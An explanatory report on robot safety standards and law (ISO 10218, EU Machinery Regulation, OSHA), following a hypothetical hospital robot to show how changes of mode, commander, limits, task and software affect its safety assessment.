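# Robot safety standards and changes of authority during operation

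## How robot safety is assured, and what can change during operation

Robot safety standards are technical documents on how to design, build and install robots so that they do not injure people. The best known is ISO 10218, for industrial robots, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Laws back these standards, chiefly machinery law in the European Union and workplace safety law in the United States. Both rely on assessing a robot before it is used. Someone states what the robot is for, works out how it could hurt people while doing it, and reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

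A robot in service rarely stays as it was when its safety was assessed. People switch it into other modes, hand it over to one another, raise and lower its limits, move it to other places and load new software onto it. The assessment may no longer hold after any of these changes.

A hypothetical hospital keeps a mobile robot, a wheeled base with an arm on top, in its stockroom. The supplier assessed it only for picking boxed supplies off the shelves and carrying them to a hatch, in a locked room where only trained stock staff work. In one week, four things happen without any change to the robot's hardware. A technician uses the teach pendant, the handheld unit for moving and programming a robot, to correct the arm's position at one shelf. The robot gets stuck between two trolleys, and a remote operator in another building drives it free. A dispatcher who is short of porters sends it down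 a corridor that visitors use. Then an overnight update enables it to grasp soft bags, which it could not pick up before.

### From intended use to instructions

ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machinery, sets out the process that the other standards build on. The process begins with the limits of the machine, which include its intended use and operating modes, the people who will work with it and their training, the space it moves through, and its service life. The limits also include misuse a designer can reasonably foresee, such as a clerk reaching past the moving arm to save time.

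The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, teaches its inspectors the same order. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* starts with the robot's intended use, including unusual sequences, and the spaces it can reach. The assessor then lists every task that each worker will perform near the robot and the hazards of each task. "Worker" is meant broadly, and the manual's example of an easily missed task is changing the lamp above the robot.

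For each hazard, the assessor estimates the risk from how bad the injury could be and how likely it is. Likelihood depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether a person could get out of the way. If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it and the assessment is repeated, because a new guard can introduce a new hazard.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to reduce risk in a fixed order. They must first remove or reduce the hazard through design, then add protective measures against what remains, and only then warn users about the rest. A warning cannot replace a protective measure that the manufacturer could have fitted. For the stockroom robot, the three steps could be a light arm with a rounded gripper, a laser scanner that slows the base when someone is near,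 and training for the staff.

The scanner is only as good as the control system behind it. If the sensor, the logic or the brakes fail, the risk goes up at once, which makes the slowing of the base a *safety function*. Two standards grade how reliably such a function must work. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL), from a up to e, and IEC 62061, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, uses safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 up to 3. Both scales rest on the average frequency of dangerous failures, so they line up:

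| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

Besides the failure rate, both standards set requirements for the circuit's structure, fault detection and software development.

ISO 13849-1 has a decision tree for choosing a performance level (PL), based on whether the injury would be serious, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could avoid the harm. In the aisle, the heavy base can crush someone against a shelf and staff are present all day, but they know the robot and can usually step aside. These answers lead to PL d, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years, of continuous running. In the visitors' corridor, some people are on crutches, so the assessment can't assume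 they could avoid the harm, and the tree leads to PL e.

A performance level (PL) measures only reliability. A scanner built to PL e, with a detection field sized for a stockroom aisle, will monitor that field just as reliably in a corridor where the field is too short.

ISO 10218 now relies heavily on safety functions. The first part of the revised standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers them in several clauses and a mandatory annex. Maren Roush, a standards manager who worked with the committees, said in Mehta's *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification* (2025) that the new US edition contains more than 30 safety functions, compared with two or three in the 2012 edition.

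Validation checks that the finished installation does what the risk assessment assumed. OSHA warns employers that trusting the installer or looking over the installation is not enough. Its manual calls for a review of the risk assessment, drawings, safety settings and sensor tests. It also calls for force and pressure measurements where the robot may touch people. The installer tests the robot at the user's site, and the user verifies the result before the first start.

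The instructions come last and state the intended use, the remaining risks and the training that people need. ISO 10218-1 gives intended use its own heading in the instruction handbook, and that section is the natural place to check later whether the robot may do something else.

A finding of safety from this process applies only to a particular robot in a particular setting and use. OSHA's manual calls for separate risk assessments even for two identical robots in the same plant, because one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway. Roush makes a similar point about the term "collaborative robot", which the standards committees are now dropping. He argues that whether people can safely share a space with a robot depends on the application and its surroundings, not just on the robot.

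A narrow assessment can still cover later changes. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to consider the machine's whole foreseeable lifetime, so an assessor who considered reprogramming at the shelf has already covered the technician's visit, but probably never considered the corridor. A good first test for any later change is whether the original assessment foresaw it.

### Three types of standard

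Machinery safety standards come in three types. Type-A standards, such as ISO 12100, apply to all machines. Type-B standards cover one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. For example, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 cover the reliability of control systems, and ISO 13855 covers the distance between a safeguard and the hazard. Type-C standards cover one kind of machine. ISO 10218 is the type-C standard for industrial robots.

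When a type-C standard conflicts with a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes precedence. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 chapter by chapter and finds this status unchanged. The rule exists because the committee behind a type-C standard has already studied the hazards of that particular machine. A general standard also has to suit presses and packaging lines, so it cannot allow for the fact that someone teaching a robot may have to stand within its reach. For example, ISO 13849-1 gives designers a way to derive the performance level for any function, but a type-C standard can fix the level for a named function, and the designer then uses that level.

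The type-C standard takes precedence over other standards, but not over the law. The general standards still apply to anything it does not address. It also applies only to machines within its scope. ISO 10218-1:2025 excludes healthcare robots and mobile platforms, so it probably does not cover a hospital robot on wheels.

### What legal force the standards have

ISO standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer can choose not to use them and demonstrate safety another way. Standards have legal force only through the laws that refer to them.

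European machinery law states its "essential health and safety requirements" in general terms and leaves most of the technical detail to standards, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Once the European Commission publishes the reference of a European standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. They can still rebut this *presumption of conformity*, but a manufacturer who takes another route has to prove conformity without it. The presumption's scope matters for robots that change in service, because complying with a standard creates no presumption about events the standard does not deal with.

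The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Hartmann and colleagues describe the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 as a global document without mandatory regional endorsement, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) has since listed both parts, in September 2026. That listing is under the old Directive, and the same decision repeals the entire list from 20 January 2027, so the presumption of conformity it gives lasts about four and a half months. After that date, a robot maker can rely on the presumption only if the standard is listed under the Regulation itself. The Commission had not yet published the first such list in April 2026, when it told its expert group on machinery that publication was a priority, according to the minutes in MEG (2026).

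Safety functions that use artificial intelligence have their own interim arrangement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers may rely on standards listed under the AI Act until machinery standards for AI exist.

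In the United States, by contrast, OSHA has no rules specific to robots, and its *Robotics* web page states that the industry's own standards are not OSHA regulations. Employers must still follow some general rules, including those on machine guarding and on locking off energy during servicing. Where no such rule applies, the General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

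Under this clause, OSHA can cite an employer for a recognised hazard and use R15.06, the US adoption of ISO 10218, as evidence that the industry knows the hazard and has a workable remedy. It cannot cite the employer for breaching R15.06 itself, so the connection is looser than Mehta suggests in describing R15.06 as a voluntary standard that "falls under" the clause.

The two systems also apply at different times. EU machinery law applies to the maker when the machine is sold or first used, so it needs special rules for what happens afterwards. The General Duty Clause applies to the employer every working day, so it covers the robot in the corridor without anyone having to decide whether the robot is still the same machine. European employers also have a continuing duty, but it comes from separate laws on the use of work equipment.

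### Who answers for what

The manufacturer makes the robot. The integrator combines it with a gripper, sensors and safeguards to build a working application, and assesses that application. The user is the organisation that puts the robot to work, usually the employer, and the operator is the person who controls it at a given moment. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation places duties on integrators, although it does not list them among the "economic operators" it defines. A bare robot arm is partly completed machinery, since it cannot do a specific job until someone equips and installs it. Its maker must prepare technical documentation, assembly instructions and a "declaration of incorporation". Whoever turns the arm into a complete machine becomes that machine's manufacturer and has to assess its conformity, sign the EU declaration and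 affix the CE marking. The manufacturer assesses most machinery itself, but some listed categories need an outside "notified body". If the hospital bought an arm and a base and combined them for its own stockroom, it would be the manufacturer. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a finished machine also takes on a manufacturer's duties.

In the United States, OSHA holds the integrator responsible for completing and documenting the risk assessment before the robot goes into operation, and for giving the results to the employer. The employer must then keep the application compliant by periodically testing whether the conditions of use still match the original installation, and by assessing new or modified tasks before anyone performs them. The manual suggests comparing checksums as a quick check. These are short codes that a computer calculates from the safety settings and that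 change when a setting changes. A quarterly comparison would catch a speed limit that someone had raised and left that way, but it would miss an afternoon when the robot operated among visitors with its settings unchanged.

Operators have the lightest formal duties. They must follow the instructions and their training, while the parties above them are responsible for assessment. Of the three people who direct the robot in the example, only the dispatcher took it outside its intended use. The dispatcher may not think of assigning deliveries on a screen as operating the robot.

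### Operating authority and five ways it changes

*Operating authority* means what a robot may do at a given moment, and who or what may command it. The standards do not use this term but cover its parts separately, under headings such as modes, means of control and speed limits. *Capability* means what the robot is able to do, whether or not anyone permits it.

A robot's authority and capability can change independently. When the hospital opens the corridor to the robot, only its authority grows, because its wheels could already take it there. The update that teaches the robot to grasp soft bags adds only capability until the hospital approves that task. In ordinary use, a robot can often do much more than it is authorized to do. According to OSHA's manual, robots that limit their force so they can work in contact with people usually run at much lower speeds and payloads than they could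 physically manage. Safety functions keep such a robot within its permitted range, so their PL or SIL also measures how dependably they enforce the limits of its authority.

Five kinds of change in service affect authority, or the basis on which someone granted it:

| Change of | What differs afterwards | In the stockroom |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | The functions and safeguards in force | The technician switches from automatic to manual to teach the arm |
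| Commander | The person, station or program whose commands take effect | The remote operator takes over from the navigation software |
| Limits | The speed, force or space that the robot must not exceed | The base drops to a lower speed cap in the corridor |
| Task or place | The job, the tool or the surroundings | The dispatcher sends the robot among visitors |
| Software | The program that turns commands and sensor data into motion | The update adds a way of grasping |

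Real events usually involve more than one kind of change. When the technician switches the robot to manual mode, this also changes who commands it and what limits apply, since OSHA's manual caps speed in that mode at 250 millimetres per second. The remote operator may need to suspend a safeguard as well as steer. If the scanner is holding the base still because a trolley is too close, for example, the operator could have to override it from a building where nobody can see the whole aisle.

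The changes in the table also differ in how easily the robot can detect a mistake. A change of mode, commander or limits takes effect inside the control system, so an engineer can build in a check, such as a selector that locks or a rule that only one control station works at a time. A change of place may not register there. The controller treats the dispatcher's order as one more destination, so the robot will carry it out unless someone has marked the corridor as forbidden.

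## Switching between operating modes

An operating mode is a defined state of a robot's control system with its own permitted functions and safeguards, so switching modes replaces one set of safeguards with another. A robot needs more than one mode because people work near it in different ways. In production, they can usually stay behind a fence, or the robot can slow down when they come close. Someone teaching the arm a new position has to stand next to it and watch the gripper, which would be impossible if a safeguard stopped the robot whenever a person came near.

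### The modes in ISO 10218

ISO lists "mode requirements" among the main changes in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1. *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* (Nelson Shea, 2022), a slide preview of the draft for the robot maker Universal Robots, lists automatic mode and reduced-speed manual mode as required and high-speed manual mode as optional. Hartmann and colleagues found that the published text of Part 2, which is for integrators, allows the high-speed mode only for verifying programs, not for production.

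| | Automatic | Manual, reduced speed | Manual, high speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Running the task program | Teaching and setting up | Verifying a program |
| Status | Required | Required | Optional |
| Speed | Whatever the application's risk assessment allows | At most 250 mm/s | Above 250 mm/s |
| Source of commands | The task program | A person with a pendant | A person with a pendant |
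| Main protection | Guards and sensors | Low speed and an enabling device | An enabling device and stricter safeguarding |

The 250 mm/s limit gives a person time to react. If someone takes half a second to notice the arm coming towards them, the arm travels 125 mm in that time. At 2 m/s it would travel one metre.

Christian Leng, a safety specialist at the automation company KEBA, explains in the company's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) that the control system of a Class II robot must safely monitor its speed in this mode. Setting a low speed in the program isn't enough. Class II covers almost all industrial robots. A Class I robot has at most 10 kilograms of moving mass and can't exceed 50 newtons or 250 mm/s even with every limit removed. The draft did not require the reduced-speed function for Class I because these robots are already within the limit.

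According to Nelson Shea, the reduced-speed requirements also apply to any additional axis that can affect the speed of the tool, such as a rail that carries the robot. The stockroom robot's wheels can affect the speed of its gripper in the same way. If the base rolls forward at 200 mm/s while the arm reaches forward at 200 mm/s, the gripper approaches the technician at 400 mm/s.

High-speed manual mode exists because a program that works at low speed may fail at full speed. For example, a box can slip out of the gripper on a fast turn, and the programmer may need to be close to see why. The draft also had a function limiting how long the robot can stay at high speed, although only at PL a.

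Accounts of the manual high-speed mode differ. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* reports that the final drafts no longer permit "process observation", which means manual operation at high speed with some protective devices switched off. KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work. Hartmann and colleagues, who read the published edition, still found a high-speed mode. Both accounts can be correct if the ban applies to watching production at full speed with safeguards off, and the remaining mode is only for testing a program.

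A robot that hands parts to a worker is normally in automatic mode. Both KAN and Nelson Shea stress that there is no "collaborative mode". Within automatic mode, a safety function protects the worker, for example by limiting the robot's force or keeping the robot at a distance.

### From selecting a mode to activating it

To change modes, a person chooses a mode on a selector. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article from the American National Standards Institute, describes one that locks in each position, such as a key switch. Each position must be clearly identifiable and allow only one mode. The key comes out in every position, so a technician can switch the robot to manual, keep the key and know that nobody will switch it back while the technician is next to the arm.

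A manufacturer can replace the key switch with access codes or another method that restricts who can use certain functions. Whoever has the key or the code can change the mode, so the restriction depends on how carefully the employer hands them out. If the hospital leaves the key in the switch, anyone who walks into the stockroom can select manual mode.

The control system then has to activate the selected mode. In the final drafts, activation is a safety function, which Nelson Shea lists as PL d, but selection does not have to be. A manufacturer can therefore use an ordinary touchscreen for selection, as long as the safety-related part of the controller activates the mode and monitors which mode is active.

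Suppose a technician presses manual, but a fault in the touchscreen software selects automatic. The safety controller activates automatic mode with all of its safeguards, so the robot will stop or slow down when the technician comes near. The technician can't do the job but is protected. A reliable activation function prevents the dangerous combination of automatic speed with manual safeguards. According to KAN, selection and activation are separate because this prevents hazards from a wrong selection without complex additions to the programming device.

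Changing the mode must not by itself set the robot moving. The 2011 edition already required this, and also required the selector to show the chosen mode unambiguously. In the European edition of the 2025 text, ISO links parts of the clause on modes to the legal rule on starting machinery. Under that rule, a machine should normally start only when someone deliberately operates a control meant for starting it. Turning the key back to automatic therefore makes the robot ready to run, but a person still has to start it.

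### The three-position enabling device

In manual mode, the person next to the robot holds an enabling device, usually a spring-loaded switch on the back or side of the pendant. It has three positions:

- Released: the robot stops, or stays still.
- Pressed halfway: the robot may move, if the person also gives a motion command.
- Pressed all the way: the robot stops.

The switch has a third position because some people let go of what they are holding when frightened, while others clench their hand. With a two-position switch, a person who clenched would keep the robot moving.

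According to both KAN and Nelson Shea, any portable control station that can start motion needs an emergency stop and a three-position enabling device, whether it is a traditional pendant, a phone, or a tablet. A tablet that only displays data doesn't need either, and Class I robots are exempt. An ordinary phone app therefore can't serve as a pendant for a Class II robot.

OSHA notes that a programmer teaching a robot in a large or complex system can activate the wrong function by mistake, and may be standing within the robot's reach. The enabling device lets the programmer stop that function without looking for a button, though it doesn't prevent the mistake.

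A three-position enabling switch protects the person holding it, but a colleague on the other side of the arm depends on that person noticing the danger. If someone tapes the switch in its middle position to rest their hand, neither letting go nor clenching will stop the robot.

### What EU law requires

Under Annex III, point 1.2.5 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the selected mode must override every other control or operating mode except the emergency stop. If different modes need different protective measures or work procedures, the machine must have a selector that locks in each position, and each position must correspond to one mode. The manufacturer may instead use another selection method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. ISO 10218 follows this wording closely.

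The rule becomes stricter when a machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled, as a robot often does during teaching. The selector must then do four things at once:

1. Disable all other modes. A delivery order from the dispatcher must not start the robot while the technician is teaching it.
2. Allow hazardous functions only through controls that a person has to keep holding.
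3. Allow those functions only under reduced-risk conditions, and prevent hazards from linked sequences. The speed limit meets the first half. The second half means, for example, that moving the arm to the hatch must not also close the hatch on someone's hand.
4. Prevent anyone from triggering a hazardous function by acting on the machine's sensors, whether deliberately or not. If a light beam normally tells the gripper that a box has arrived, the technician's sleeve must not make the gripper close.

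If a machine can't meet all four conditions together, the selector must activate other protective measures that make the area safe to work in. The operator must also be able to control the parts they are working on from the adjustment point.

High-speed manual mode does not clearly meet the third condition, since full speed is hard to describe as reduced risk. That may be why Part 2 requires stricter safeguarding for this mode.

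The old Machinery Directive has almost the same rule under the same number. A table in the European edition of ISO 10218-1 matches clause 5.2.7 (modes) to that point of the Directive. The equivalent table in Part 2, from ISO (2025), lists clauses 5.7.2 (modes) and 5.7.6.2 (local control). Neither table refers to the Regulation, but the engineering should remain good evidence once the Directive is gone, because the legal requirement has barely changed.

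### The technician and the pendant

A stockroom robot has been stopping a few centimetres too far to the left at one shelf, and a technician comes to correct it. ISO 10218 probably doesn't cover this robot, but a supplier could reasonably give it the operating modes in that standard.

The technician turns the key to manual and takes it out. The safety controller stops the robot's automatic work, ignores the dispatcher's queue, caps the speed at 250 mm/s and blocks all motion until someone holds the enabling device. It may also reduce the scanner's detection field, because the technician would otherwise be standing inside it and the base would not move.

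From this point, the technician's safety depends much more on their own actions. In automatic mode, the scanner would react to anyone in the aisle. Now a stock clerk who walks up behind the robot is protected only by its low speed and the technician's attention. The supplier therefore has to consider in its risk assessment whether other people can enter the aisle during teaching.

The technician presses the switch halfway, moves the gripper to the right and stores the new position. When the arm swings closer than expected, the technician flinches and squeezes the switch, which stops the arm. A test run at reduced speed looks fine. The robot has no high-speed manual mode, so to test at full speed, the technician leaves the aisle, turns the key back to automatic and starts the robot with a separate command.

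Throughout this, the control system has checked the mode, the speed and the switch, but not the position the technician stored. If that position makes the arm stick out into the aisle every time it reaches the shelf, automatic mode will repeat the error at full speed, with the safeguards the supplier chose for the old position.

### Personal care robots

ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the safety standard for personal care robots, such as robots that fetch things at home or devices that help people walk. It classifies operating modes by how much a person intervenes. In manual mode, a person operates the robot directly, for example with a joystick. In semi-autonomous mode, the robot carries out its task with partial human intervention, and in autonomous mode it does so without direct intervention.

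ISO 10218 sorts modes differently, mainly by which safeguards are in force. It has no semi-autonomous mode for factory robots because it assumes that either a program or a person with a pendant is moving the robot. A walking aid that steadies its user while the user chooses the direction does not clearly fit that scheme.

The revision of ISO 13482 will widen its scope from personal care robots to all service robots, including professional and commercial ones, except industrial and medical robots. BSI, the UK's national standards body, explains that the market has grown and split into many types of robot since 2014, each with its own sources of hazard. Carrying supplies around a hospital does not by itself make a robot a medical device, so the revised standard may suit the stockroom robot better than ISO 10218 does.

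ISO sent out *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) as a draft for voting. It registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as in the approval phase in June 2026. Planning around a publication date would be unwise. When the final drafts of ISO 10218 went to the European assessor in March 2022, the best-case forecast was publication in mid-2023, but the standard came out in February 2025.

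### Robots that adjust their own autonomy

Under both standards, a robot has a fixed list of modes. The designer chooses the modes, assesses the safeguards for each and gives each mode a position on the selector. This keeps validation manageable. With three modes, there are six possible switches between them, and an engineer can test them all. If a robot could set its navigation, grasping and speed control separately, each to one of five levels of autonomy, it would have 125 combined states and 15,500 possible switches between them.

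Some robots vary how much they decide for themselves. Suppose new software gives the stockroom robot three levels of autonomy. When it recognises a box clearly, it picks the box without help. When it doesn't, it sends a picture to a clerk, who taps the right box on a screen. When it can't find a route, it signals for a person to steer.

The first two levels fit within automatic mode in ISO 10218. The clerk's tap changes which box the arm reaches for, but a program still moves the arm and the same safeguards apply. The third level doesn't fit as easily. If the person steers from beside the robot with a pendant, that is manual mode, and a person has to turn the key to enter it, so the robot can only stop and signal for the change. If the person steers from elsewhere, the rules on remote control apply.

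Under ISO 13482, the second level is semi-autonomous, and the third may be too, depending on how much of the steering the robot does. If both are, the label would be accurate for a robot whose clerk taps a screen twice a day and for one whose operator guides every turn, so people nearby would learn very little from it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes a clearer distinction for mobile machines. It defines "autonomous mode" as one in which all the machine's essential safety functions work in its travel and working area without permanent interaction from an operator. A robot can ask a clerk for help choosing boxes and still meet this definition, but not if it relies on the clerk to notice that someone is in its way.

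A robot can therefore adjust its own autonomy within a listed mode as long as that mode's safeguards are sufficient at every level of autonomy. If the software also changes the safeguards, it creates a new mode that has no position on the selector. This would happen, for example, if the robot passed closer to people whenever a clerk was watching its camera, on the assumption that the clerk would step in. The designer could make this mode legitimate by assessing it in advance and adding it to the list, but the robot couldn't do so while it was running.

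### When people mistake the mode

All of these arrangements depend on people knowing which mode the machine is in. Sometimes they don't, and the best-known evidence comes from aviation. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots used the same knob to set either the angle of descent, where "3.3" meant 3.3 degrees, or the rate of descent, where "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. That rate was nearly four times as fast as the approach required. The investigators could not prove which error had occurred, but they considered confusion between the two modes one of the most likely explanations.

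In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that keeping track of modes becomes harder when a system can change mode without a direct command, for example when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. A pilot who did nothing to cause the change has no reason to check for it.

A lockable key switch avoids much of this problem, because the mode changes only when a person turns the key, and the key's position stays visible. An access code entered on a touchscreen has no visible position, so the display matters more. The annex of symbols in ISO 10218-1 is only advisory. Hartmann and colleagues report that it has grown from two symbols to seven and now includes symbols for power off, emergency stop and external control.

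Evidence from cockpits may not fully apply to robots, since pilots handle many more modes at much higher speed. But pilots are also highly trained, unlike the people around a hospital robot. If the robot changes its own level of autonomy within automatic mode, the mode display stays the same, so a porter who saw a colleague steering it a minute ago may assume that someone is still watching where it goes.

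## Transferring command between people, control stations and software

A change of commander replaces the person, station or program whose orders a robot carries out. It can happen without a change of mode, which replaces the safeguards around the robot. Two people can end up commanding one robot at the same time, or each can believe that the other is in command. The rules cover simultaneous command in detail, but cover the transfer itself much less.

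### One source of command at a time

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for robot systems in an industrial environment* (2020), a draft of the revised ISO 10218-1, defines *single-point-of-control*, a safety function, as the ability to operate a robot so that only one source of control can start its motion and no other source can override that one.

The mode selector already gives some of this protection, because manual mode blocks commands meant for automatic mode. It doesn't help when two stations can command the robot in the same mode. If a technician is teaching the arm with a hand between the gripper and the shelf, and a colleague picks up a tablet that also works as a pendant, single point of control keeps the tablet from moving the arm.

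The definition covers only the start of motion, so another station can still stop the robot. By the same reading, the dispatcher can keep adding deliveries to the queue and an office screen can keep showing the robot's position, since neither starts the robot moving.

In the 2020 draft, the clause was among the general rules on controls, next to labelling and status indication. In the published Part 1, it is 5.5.1, the first item under "Other safety functions". Part 2 has a matching clause for the integrator, 5.7.5. The manufacturer has to state the function's reliability and response time in the handbook, as for every safety function.

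Hartmann and colleagues report that safety functions must have a reliability of PL d or SIL 2 on Class II robots, and PL b or SIL 1 on the small, weak robots of Class I. Individual functions can have a different level, as the time limit on high-speed manual mode did in the draft. An engineer should therefore check the level for the single-point-of-control function in Annex C, the mandatory table of safety functions, before relying on the general levels.

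A failure of the lock between two stations is easy to miss because it has no effect until someone at the second station gives a command, perhaps months later. The controller therefore needs a way to test the lock, for example by checking at every start-up that it rejects a command from a station that should have no control.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation has its own version of the rule in Annex III, point 1.2.2. If a machine has more than one control position, using one must block the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. The same point sets conditions on what people at each position can see and reach:

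- From each control position, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning by sound or light before it starts, and people must have time to leave or to prevent the start.
- Where necessary, the machine must accept commands only from positions in predetermined places. A supplier could make the pendant work only inside the stockroom, for instance.
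- If there are several operating positions, each must have all the controls it needs, and the operators must not hinder or endanger one another.

### Local and remote control

Single-point-of-control ensures that one station commands the robot, but it doesn't determine which one. Clause 5.7.6 of ISO 10218-2, on local and remote control, covers this. The 2020 ISO draft defines local control as a state in which people can operate a machine only from its own control panel or pendant. Remote control comes from elsewhere, such as over a network. Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2011 edition had only basic requirements for where controls are located. The 2025 edition sets conditions for activating remote control and gives local control priority.

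There is a good case for giving the local station priority, because the person there is the one the robot can hit and can see things that no camera shows. A remote operator should not be able to take command from a technician who is using the pendant, but a technician who arrives while a remote operator has command should be able to take it.

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains no such preference. Under point 1.2.2, the control position in use disables the other, so a compliant machine could leave the technician beside it with only a stop button.

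Giving local control priority can also cause problems. A clerk who switches to local control during a remote manoeuvre may take over an arm that is already swinging across the aisle. A designer can avoid this by making the robot stop whenever control passes from one station to another.

ANSI describes "remote" as a third position of the pendant's mode switch, alongside "teach" and "play". Hartmann and colleagues list only the manual modes and automatic as modes in ISO 10218, with remote control in a separate clause. The two accounts differ mostly in labelling, because a robot switched to "remote" usually still runs its program automatically but takes its start signal from outside.

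Remote operators often have trouble seeing what they control. Dickey's *Introduction to Industrial Robot Safety ISO 10218 Parts 1 and 2*, a slide course on the 2011 edition, includes a sample requirement that control stations should be placed where the operator can observe the working area "whenever practicable". That phrase allows an exception when the cost and difficulty are out of proportion to the risk avoided. A console in another building needs this exception, and cameras have to replace the direct view.

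In Part 2, ISO gives "remote interventions" and "control station(s)" their own headings in the instruction handbook, where a buyer can check whether the integrator planned for remote control.

Machines that people always control directly may fall outside the standard. The 2020 draft excluded teleoperated manipulators by name. The published scope does not list them among its exclusions, but ISO still defines an industrial robot as automatically controlled and reprogrammable, and an arm that only copies its operator's hand movements is neither.

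### Several robots under one control

*Span of control* is the set of machines that a control device acts on. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on span of control in general, on the span of emergency stops, and on operating modes in cells with several robots.

Suppose the hospital buys a second robot for the same stockroom. Starting both robots with one button would be dangerous because the operator may be watching only one of them, whereas stopping both when only one is in trouble wastes a little time. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires a remote control for mobile machinery to affect only the intended machine and functions. Each control unit must also clearly identify the machine it controls.

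The operator's display also has to identify which robot the video comes from. If the console displays "robot 2" while the screen still shows video from robot 1, the operator will steer robot 2 using robot 1's camera view.

While the technician teaches robot 1 in manual mode, robot 2 may still be making deliveries in the same aisle. The enabling switch on the pendant stops robot 1 when the technician lets go, but it has no effect on robot 2 unless the integrator has extended the switch's span of control to include it. The integrator can instead keep robot 2 out of the aisle until teaching is over.

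### Pendants without a cable

A cable shows which robot a pendant commands, and a broken cable is simple for the controller to detect. A radio pendant needs other ways to provide both. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 2 sets requirements in 5.7.8.4 for three functions, which usually work as follows:

- **Pairing:** The pendant and one robot set up an exclusive link before the pendant can give any commands. Without it, a technician could move a robot in the next aisle by mistake.
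- **Detecting a lost signal:** The pendant sends a signal at short, regular intervals. If none arrives within a set time, the controller stops the robot.
- **Unique identification:** The technician can tell exactly which robot the pendant controls.

A longer time limit for a lost signal means the robot stops less often for brief interference, but the arm travels farther before it starts to brake. An arm moving at 250 mm/s travels 50 mm if the controller waits 0.2 seconds and 250 mm if it waits a full second.

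In an emergency, someone may grab a wireless pendant from a shelf and press its red button, although the pendant has no link to the robot in front of them. The supplier has to make it obvious whether the button works, for example by lighting it only while the link is active.

ISO lists IEC 62745:2017, a standard on cableless control systems for machinery, among the normative references of Part 1, so anyone who claims to follow Part 1 must also follow at least some of IEC 62745. The normative references of Part 2 include Part 1 but not IEC 62745.

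Point 1.2.6 of the EU's old Machinery Directive covered failures of the power supply, and the Machinery Regulation explicitly adds failures of the communication network. Neither the loss of a connection nor its return may lead to a hazard. The robot must not start unexpectedly when the connection returns, and a lost connection must not prevent it from stopping if someone has already given the stop command.

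### Guiding the robot by hand

In *hand-guided control*, a person moves the arm by pushing or pulling a handle, usually near the gripper. Sensors measure the force, the controller turns it into motion commands, and the motors carry the weight. Command of the arm's motion passes from the program to whoever holds the handle.

In a typical design, the robot brings a heavy box to an agreed point and stops with its motors still powered. A safety function called monitored standstill checks that it stays still. A person then takes the handle and presses an enabling device, and the arm follows their hand. When they let go, the arm returns to monitored standstill. The program takes over again only after the person has moved clear.

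The European edition of Part 1 matches the clause on hand-guided control to several legal requirements, including the old Directive's rule on *hold-to-run* controls, which keep a machine moving only while a person holds them. Gripping the handle therefore both guides the arm and shows that someone has taken command and still has it. A remote operator's console can't show this as easily, because the operator may have left the room with the session open.

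People also use hand guiding to teach a robot, leading its arm through a path that the robot will later repeat. Command passes to the person in the same way, but the path they record continues to affect the robot after they let go.

### Keeping out unauthorised commands

Rules on who may command a robot have little value if anyone on the network can impersonate an authorized control station. Hartmann and colleagues found nothing on cybersecurity in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. In the 2025 edition, clause 5.1.16 of Part 1 requires the manufacturer to carry out a cyber threat assessment to identify how an attack could make the robot unsafe. The clause also covers secure communication interfaces, user authentication and, where the assessment shows a need, encryption.

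Clause 5.2.16 of Part 2 gives the integrator similar duties for the finished application, including measures against unauthorised access to the controls. The handbook must describe the protections, such as firewalls and recovery plans, and what the user has to do, such as installing updates.

Interference can corrupt a command sent to a robot, and a slow network can deliver "move forward" two seconds late, when someone is standing in the way. An attacker can also send a message that appears to come from the remote console. The 2025 edition introduces the term "masked message" in this context and requires protection against corruption, delay and masking.

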